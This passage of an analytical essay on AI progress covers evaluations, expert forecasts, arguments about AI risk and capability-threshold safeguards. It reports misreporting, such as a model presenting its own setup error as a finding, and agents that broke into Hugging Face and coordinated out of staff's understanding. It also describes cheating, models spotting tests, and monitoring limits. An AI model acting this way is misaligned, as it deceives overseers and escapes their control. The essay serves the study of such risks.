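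Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models in an earlier round in October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the grading criteria. They warn that this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, since they may have met the easier criteria, and Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every piece of the models' work if a person had submitted it.

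When Astra ran a small experiment on other models, it set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A beginner might well set the budget too low, but an experienced researcher would want to know why a fifth of the data was missing. Fable had trouble with taste. Given many examples of Epoch AI's graphics, it produced a chart too crowded to read easily, whereas a staff designer made a clean and simple one.

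In November Hong found that models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious problem for any plan to have models check each other's research.

METR's newest tasks exposed similar gaps. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, thinks such gaps have become harder to describe. He says in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that they no longer consist of simple errors and made-up facts.

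The result "none on any task" is less final than it sounds. Epoch AI had already removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. A set of tasks will always look unsolved if the solved ones are removed. Two Claude models also reached the level of a contractor, though not of an employee, at analysing a data centre. The standard also works like the harsh scores in the dispute over emergent abilities, because a model that improves from meeting 65% of the criteria to meeting 95% still fails. If the two rounds are comparable, the best Claude model went from 65% to 82% within weeks, which a count of completed tasks would have missed.

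### Does AI speed up AI research?

A steady doubling could speed up if models make AI research faster. Good's intelligence explosion depended on machines that keep getting better at designing machines, and there is now evidence on whether models can help with that design work.

Models have also improved at choosing experiments, a skill they were thought to lack. *TasteVal*, which Jaffe and Sherburn published in October 2026, tests this skill on eight open-ended AI research tasks. A model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran them. Claude Opus 5.5 used its computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. Models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, which implies that they were then only about a quarter as efficient as the experts.

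That seems to conflict with METR's finding about useless test designs, but the tasks differ. In TasteVal a model tries something, sees the result and tries again. A model designing a new test of AI gets no feedback on whether the test is worth having until a person reads the design.

The evidence from inside companies is mixed. In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal index of ability had risen at a steady rate. DeepMind credited the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors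 a major factor in the lab's recent gains, The News International reported. Earlier that month, METR published a heavily redacted study of Anthropic, which found that AI might be doubling the pace of progress there, according to Newsroom America.

DeepMind's two statements can both be true. AI may do much of the work while the pace stays the same, because the remaining improvements are harder to find or because experiments have to wait for computers. If writing code takes up 30% of a research project and AI makes it ten times as fast, the project takes 0.7 + 0.03 = 0.73 of the time it used to, a speed-up of only about 1.4 times. To double the overall pace, AI has to help with the other 70% as well, and choosing experiments is a large part of that. TasteVal's result, if it carries over to larger projects, therefore matters more than the share of code that AI writes.

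Doubling the pace of research would not be an intelligence explosion. If AI makes research twice as fast and the speedup stays at two, eight months of progress takes four, and the line on the chart becomes steeper but stays straight. Good's argument requires the speedup to keep growing. None of these reports measures whether it does over several generations of models, and companies have reasons to exaggerate it to investors and understate it to regulators.

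### Where the lines run out

Like forecasts from model size, trend lines cover only abilities that someone has chosen to measure. Nobody had a trend line that could have forecast the mass cooperation among OpenAI's agents in July 2026. METR's chart put the horizon at 12 hours in February 2026. If it doubled every four months, it would reach one working month, about 167 hours, in spring 2027, and if it doubled every seven, it would get there a year later. We could not tell from either date whether a model could plan a month of research, because most of the tasks used to measure the horizon have checkable answers. A trend line can also be right on average but miss an important change, such as the jump in cyber ability in April 2026.

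The more immediate problem is that models are nearing the maximum score on some tests. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest versions of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of abstract reasoning, according to Latent Space. Some outside evaluators quoted in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* attribute such records to heavy prompt tuning. Whatever the reason, the next model can score at most 0.1 percentage points higher on ARC-AGI-3, even if it is far more capable. Tests based on unsolved mathematics and real office work leave more room for improvement, but grading office work takes people many hours, so these tests cover few tasks and a handful of models.

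## How experts and the public weigh the fear against present abilities

Where tests can't answer a question, people have to rely on judgement, so researchers have asked AI experts, experienced forecasters and the public how surprising and how dangerous they expect AI to become.

### What AI researchers expected in 2023

The largest survey of researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), asked almost directly about part of the old fear. In autumn 2023, it questioned 2,778 people who had recently published in six leading AI venues. About 650 of them judged how likely it was that at least some of the most advanced systems of 2043 would have each of eleven traits.

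| Trait | Answered "likely" or "very likely" |
|---|---|
| Find unexpected ways to achieve goals | 82.3% |
| Talk like a human expert on most topics | 81.4% |
| Frequently behave in ways that surprise people | 69.1% |

The only trait with a median answer below an even chance was taking action to gain power.

The 82.3% is weaker evidence about the future than it seems, because the hide-and-seek agents had already found unexpected ways to achieve their goals by 2019, and respondents were judging only whether some system would do so by 2043. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) collects further cases, some of them welcome, such as programs that proposed experiments which people first dismissed as impossible and later validated. So a researcher could expect surprising methods without expecting harm. The 69.1% is closer to Wiener's fear, because people can hardly supervise a system that often surprises them.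 Only 20% of respondents thought it more likely than not that users in 2028 would be able to know a system's true reasons for a choice.

Answers about the worst outcomes depended on how the question was worded. One group gave a median chance of 5% that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Another group, asked about the same outcome caused specifically by people's inability to control advanced AI, gave 10%, even though this narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one.

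Wording affected dates even more. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but they gave the same chance for every occupation only by 2116. Since an occupation consists of tasks, the two dates should be close.

### Experts, forecasters and the public in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public, and superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting contests) through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The table draws on two rounds from April to June 2026, which the institute describes in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) and *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

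| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median chance that an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050 | 62% | 70% | 35% |
| Median year by which AI does eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Share expecting AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

The public were the gloomiest about AI's overall effect, yet thought a major disaster much less likely than the experts did. These views fit together if most people expect AI to remain fairly weak and worry about everyday harms. About two thirds of the public expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, and 39% expected it to make them worse at difficult decisions. (Many of the public panel had taken part in earlier research, so they may follow the subject more closely than most people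 do.)

Experts also thought artificial general intelligence was 80% likely to arrive this century and, assuming it does, gave a median date of 2050. The institute defined this as a system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost. The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts, expects much faster change. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites the group's November update, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

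Estimates of catastrophe vary even more, partly because people use the word for very different things. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025, letting them see one another's reasons and revise their answers. The experts gave a 21.5% chance that AI with dangerous capabilities would cause catastrophic harm within five years if organisations and governments took no new measures against AI risks. They rated this risk among the most severe.

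The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the chance of a global AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% if progress was slow and 1% if it was rapid. Catastrophe there meant the deaths of more than a tenth of the world's population, or about 800 million people. For Saeri and colleagues' panel, a million deaths, a loss of $100 billion or lasting damage to democracy was enough. The gap between the panel's 21.5% and the institute's 1% therefore reflects different definitions rather than a disagreement about AI.

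Saeri and colleagues' estimates are also hard to combine. Their experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be at least 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. The risks overlap heavily, so the combined chance should be lower, but the separate estimates don't show by how much. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies.

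### How much weight opinion can bear

Respondents to Grace and colleagues' survey thought it would take 27 years for AI to have an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Levent Alpöge and Claude proved one of these, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026, about three years after the survey. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or help to solve such a problem by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the experts disagreed widely, with a quarter of answers at 30% or lower and a quarter at 81% or higher.

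Shorter-term forecasts have also underestimated progress. Experts surveyed in the spring of 2026 predicted that the best model would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success by the end of the year. METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes while the survey was still open. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, AI experts had done better, and the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic.

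Not all forecasts have been poor. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast for 2025 was about right on benchmarks, though too low on companies' revenue. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares superforecasters with specialists on 38 questions from 2022, only some of them about AI, and finds the two groups about equally accurate overall, so it is unclear whose judgement to prefer.

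Distant forecasts are harder to check. Some analysts have noticed that people tend to place general AI 15 to 25 years away, no matter when they are asked, although the evidence for this comes from a small set of old predictions. The recent surveys fit the pattern. Researchers in 2023 gave 2047 and experts in 2026 gave 2050, both 24 years ahead. The 2026 definition left out physical work, which made it easier to meet in some ways, so one might have expected an earlier date.

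The choice of respondents also affects the results. The audience at a public Harvard event put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at about 50% on average, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed averaged 16.2% on a nearly identical question. People who attend a debate on AI risk are probably more worried than most. Only 15% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted took part, so who chose to respond could also have biased that survey, in either direction.

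Surveys are good evidence that the people who build these systems expect to be surprised and don't think anyone has shown the systems to be safe. They are poor evidence about whether a particular model has a particular ability, because surveying more researchers measures their beliefs more precisely without adding to what they know about the model. The researchers' reasons are more useful than the percentages for judging what a model can do.

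### Grown, not designed

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the most pessimistic case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers grow AI systems instead of designing them. Developers understand the training procedure but cannot read a model's aims from its parameters. Training rewards a model's behaviour regardless of the inner drives behind it, and many different drives could produce the same good behaviour in training but very different behaviour when the model has new options.

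Yudkowsky and Soares draw an analogy with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who liked energy-rich food, but their descendants invented sweeteners with no energy in them, which an observer of early humans would have had trouble predicting. Yudkowsky and Soares also think engineers would lose their usual chance to learn from mistakes, because a sufficiently powerful system with the wrong aims would prevent anyone from correcting it.

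Several of the fine-tuning experiments support the first part of this argument. For example, models trained partly on insecure code answered the usual questions harmlessly but gave malicious answers when the required format changed.

However, it doesn't follow from this argument that bad aims are likely, only that good behaviour doesn't prove good aims. In arithmetic, too, many rules fit the training data, yet small networks have found the general one. People also predict the behaviour of dogs and other people reasonably well without examining their brains. In some models, a sentence giving permission to cheat was enough to stop cheating from spreading into wider misconduct, so developers have at least some influence over what a model learns about how to behave.

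Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that dogs and people are familiar kinds of mind with limited power, and that anyone taking an irreversible step should have to show that it is safe. This is a strong case for caution, but it falls well short of justifying the near-certainty in their book's title. That would require evidence about the aims that training tends to produce.

### Ability is not power

In the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish a system's ability from its power to change the world, which also depends on money, access and permission. Inventing a method, turning it into a product and getting organisations to rely on it are separate stages, and the last is usually slow. Factory owners took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because they had to rebuild their factories around the new source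 of power. Hospitals, banks and power stations have further reasons to adopt new technology slowly.

If this is right, even a sudden jump in ability leaves time to respond, and safety need not depend on getting a model's aims right. Organisations can limit what a system is allowed to do, monitor it, and make sure they can switch it off.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that AI has at least 700 million weekly users and has spread faster than the personal computer did. This rapid uptake doesn't weaken the argument much, because asking a chatbot for a recipe is very different from letting it run a hospital.

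The Hugging Face break-in is a stronger challenge to Narayanan and Kapoor's position, because an attacker does not need its victim to adopt anything. Hugging Face never decided to give OpenAI's agents a role in its business. Narayanan and Kapoor may still be partly right, since ordinary security measures might have stopped the agents, which relied on exposed login details and which OpenAI could have isolated better. But those measures have to be in place beforehand and keep up with AI's abilities. Institutions can slow AI that needs their permission much more effectively than AI that can act through badly protected software.

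### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues, whose report drew on more than 100 experts and on advisers from over 30 countries, take no side on how likely disaster is. They start by noting that the abilities of the best systems improve noticeably from month to month, while evidence about their effects takes much longer to collect and major laws usually take years. Policymakers therefore face what the report calls the evidence dilemma. If they act early, they may impose useless or harmful rules that are hard to remove, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, the harm may happen before they act.

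Better testing would help but can't remove the dilemma, according to Bengio and colleagues. Developers cannot always predict what a new model will do, and its test scores before release are an unreliable guide to its behaviour afterwards. In one study they describe, language models fine-tuned to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores hardly changed. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use. Rules can go out of date too. Some laws apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, but developers can now improve a model by giving it more computation when it answers.

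A critic could fairly say that the dilemma applies to almost any new technology and doesn't help anyone decide what to do. Regulators and companies can each quote the half that suits them. But some measures avoid the choice between acting and waiting. Rules that require companies to report incidents or disclose how they tested a model cost relatively little and produce the missing evidence. Companies can also commit now to safeguards that take effect only if a model reaches a stated level of ability.

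Governments have begun to act before the evidence is complete. On 12 June 2026, after Anthropic had released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to them. Shortly before, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts had given a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict a system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030.

### Checks that go out of date

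Sheth and colleagues are concerned with agents that keep changing after release. They argue that for such a system, safety isn't something a developer can establish once. Let h be the harm done by one of the system's products, which may be a design, a discovery or an action, and let M_t be everything the observer has learned by time t. The estimated risk of a product A is

R_t(A) = E[h(A) | M_t],

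the average harm the observer expects. The observer accepts a product if its risk is no more than some limit ε. A single check fails if an earlier product is within the limit and a later one is above it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent rewrites part of its own instructions every week, and each change has a 1% chance of making it unsafe. A developer who carefully checked the first version would find nothing wrong, but after a year, the chance that at least one change had made the agent unsafe would be about 41% (1 − 0.99⁵²).

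The formula misses the most worrying case. It uses the observer's knowledge at time t for both products, so it describes a later danger that the observer can already foresee. The old fear is about a product that looks safe at time t and turns out not to be. Novelty also doesn't imply harm, since a chess program can keep finding new moves for years without hurting anyone. Sheth and colleagues do establish that a test of today's version provides little evidence about a version that doesn't exist yet.

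They consider the objection that nobody can reliably constrain systems like this, so demanding safety first would amount to a ban and deprive society of useful discoveries. They reply that limits should depend on what could go wrong rather than apply across the board. An agent that makes art can explore freely, while one that designs drugs should go more slowly and have less access to the outside world.

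This is sensible, but one program they describe needed about a million attempts to find a useful new method for packing objects into bins, and people can't inspect that many. Sheth and colleagues suggest having cheap automatic monitors screen everything and pass the doubtful cases to better judges. That works only if the first monitor flags new kinds of danger as doubtful, and even people can miss them. OpenAI's staff saw their agents' message board but didn't understand what it meant.

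### "Today's systems cannot do this"

People who find the fear too speculative often point out that present systems can't do what is feared. A trial of AI help in biology shows how much can be concluded from that.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous requests switched off. The main measure was how many completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus used in research.

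| Share completing the core tasks | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by specialists and superforecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four people succeeded with AI and five without it. This time the forecasters had overestimated AI. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

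With only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled a novice's odds of completing the core tasks, they would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. There were some signs that AI helped. Of the participants with AI, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the AI group also did better on 21 of the 22 smaller steps. Across all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They warned against using the result as an estimate of the worst case.

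When Anthropic published its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* in September 2026, it was treating the model as having reached the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which covers non-novel weapons.

The two findings are compatible, most obviously because they concern different models. Opus 5.5 came out more than a year after the trial, and a model that gets DNA sequences right would remove one of the main obstacles the novices faced.

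They also concern different users. The trial measured the average benefit to beginners, most of them undergraduates. A developer has to consider anyone who might misuse the model, including people who already have laboratory skills and can tell a good answer from a bad one. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that help for experts matters more and will come first. The benefit to beginners also depends heavily on the task. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report that novices with AI outperformed both novices with only the internet and experts on biology tasks done at a computer.

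Finally, the burden of proof differs. Hong and colleagues looked for convincing evidence that AI helps, while a cautious developer adds safeguards when it can't rule out that AI helps. An uncertain result can therefore fall short of convincing evidence and still justify safeguards. Several companies had already released models with extra safeguards in 2025 for this reason, so even in the summer of the trial, it could have been reasonable to conclude both that AI gave no significant help and that it should be treated as dangerous.

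A statement that today's systems cannot do something needs a date, a type of user and a margin of error. Samuel's reassurance in 1960 was mostly right about the machines of his time, but a similar statement about language models may stay true for only a few months.

### From a judgement to a threshold

In 2025, twelve companies published or updated documents that describe how they will manage the risks of more capable models. Details differ, but a commitment based on a capability threshold generally works like this:

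1. The company's staff work out how someone could cause serious harm with a model, and which steps the model would make easier.
2. They describe a level of ability at which the company would consider the risk unacceptable without further safeguards. This is the threshold.
3. They test each new model with sets of questions and practical tasks, and ask specialists to try to get dangerous help from it.
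4. If the model reaches the threshold, or the tests cannot rule this out, the company applies the safeguards it promised, such as tighter access, closer monitoring or a slower release.

A company that sets a threshold has to say in advance what would change its mind, which makes it harder to explain away a bad result later. But the company usually writes the threshold, runs the tests and interprets the results itself. Bengio and colleagues note that there is no established way to check a developer's decision to accept a risk before it releases a model.

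The tests are also indirect, because testers cannot responsibly have a model design a new weapon and then build it to see whether it works. They instead use safer tasks that seem to need similar skills. This is a particular problem for Anthropic's higher threshold, which covers novel chemical and biological weapons. In November 2026, the company judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed this threshold. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance.

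Suppose a company scores models on a scale where 50 is dangerous, and starts preparing safeguards at 40 to leave a margin. Its last few models have each gained about 5 points, and the latest scores 38. If the next one gains 5, it will score 43, and the company will have one more generation to prepare. If it gains 15, it will score 53, and the company will learn of the danger only after it has built the dangerous model.

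A good test could still catch that model before its release, but by then staff may have been using it, and someone could steal it. The test must also be hard enough to detect the jump. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the public tests of exploit writing were too easy for that.
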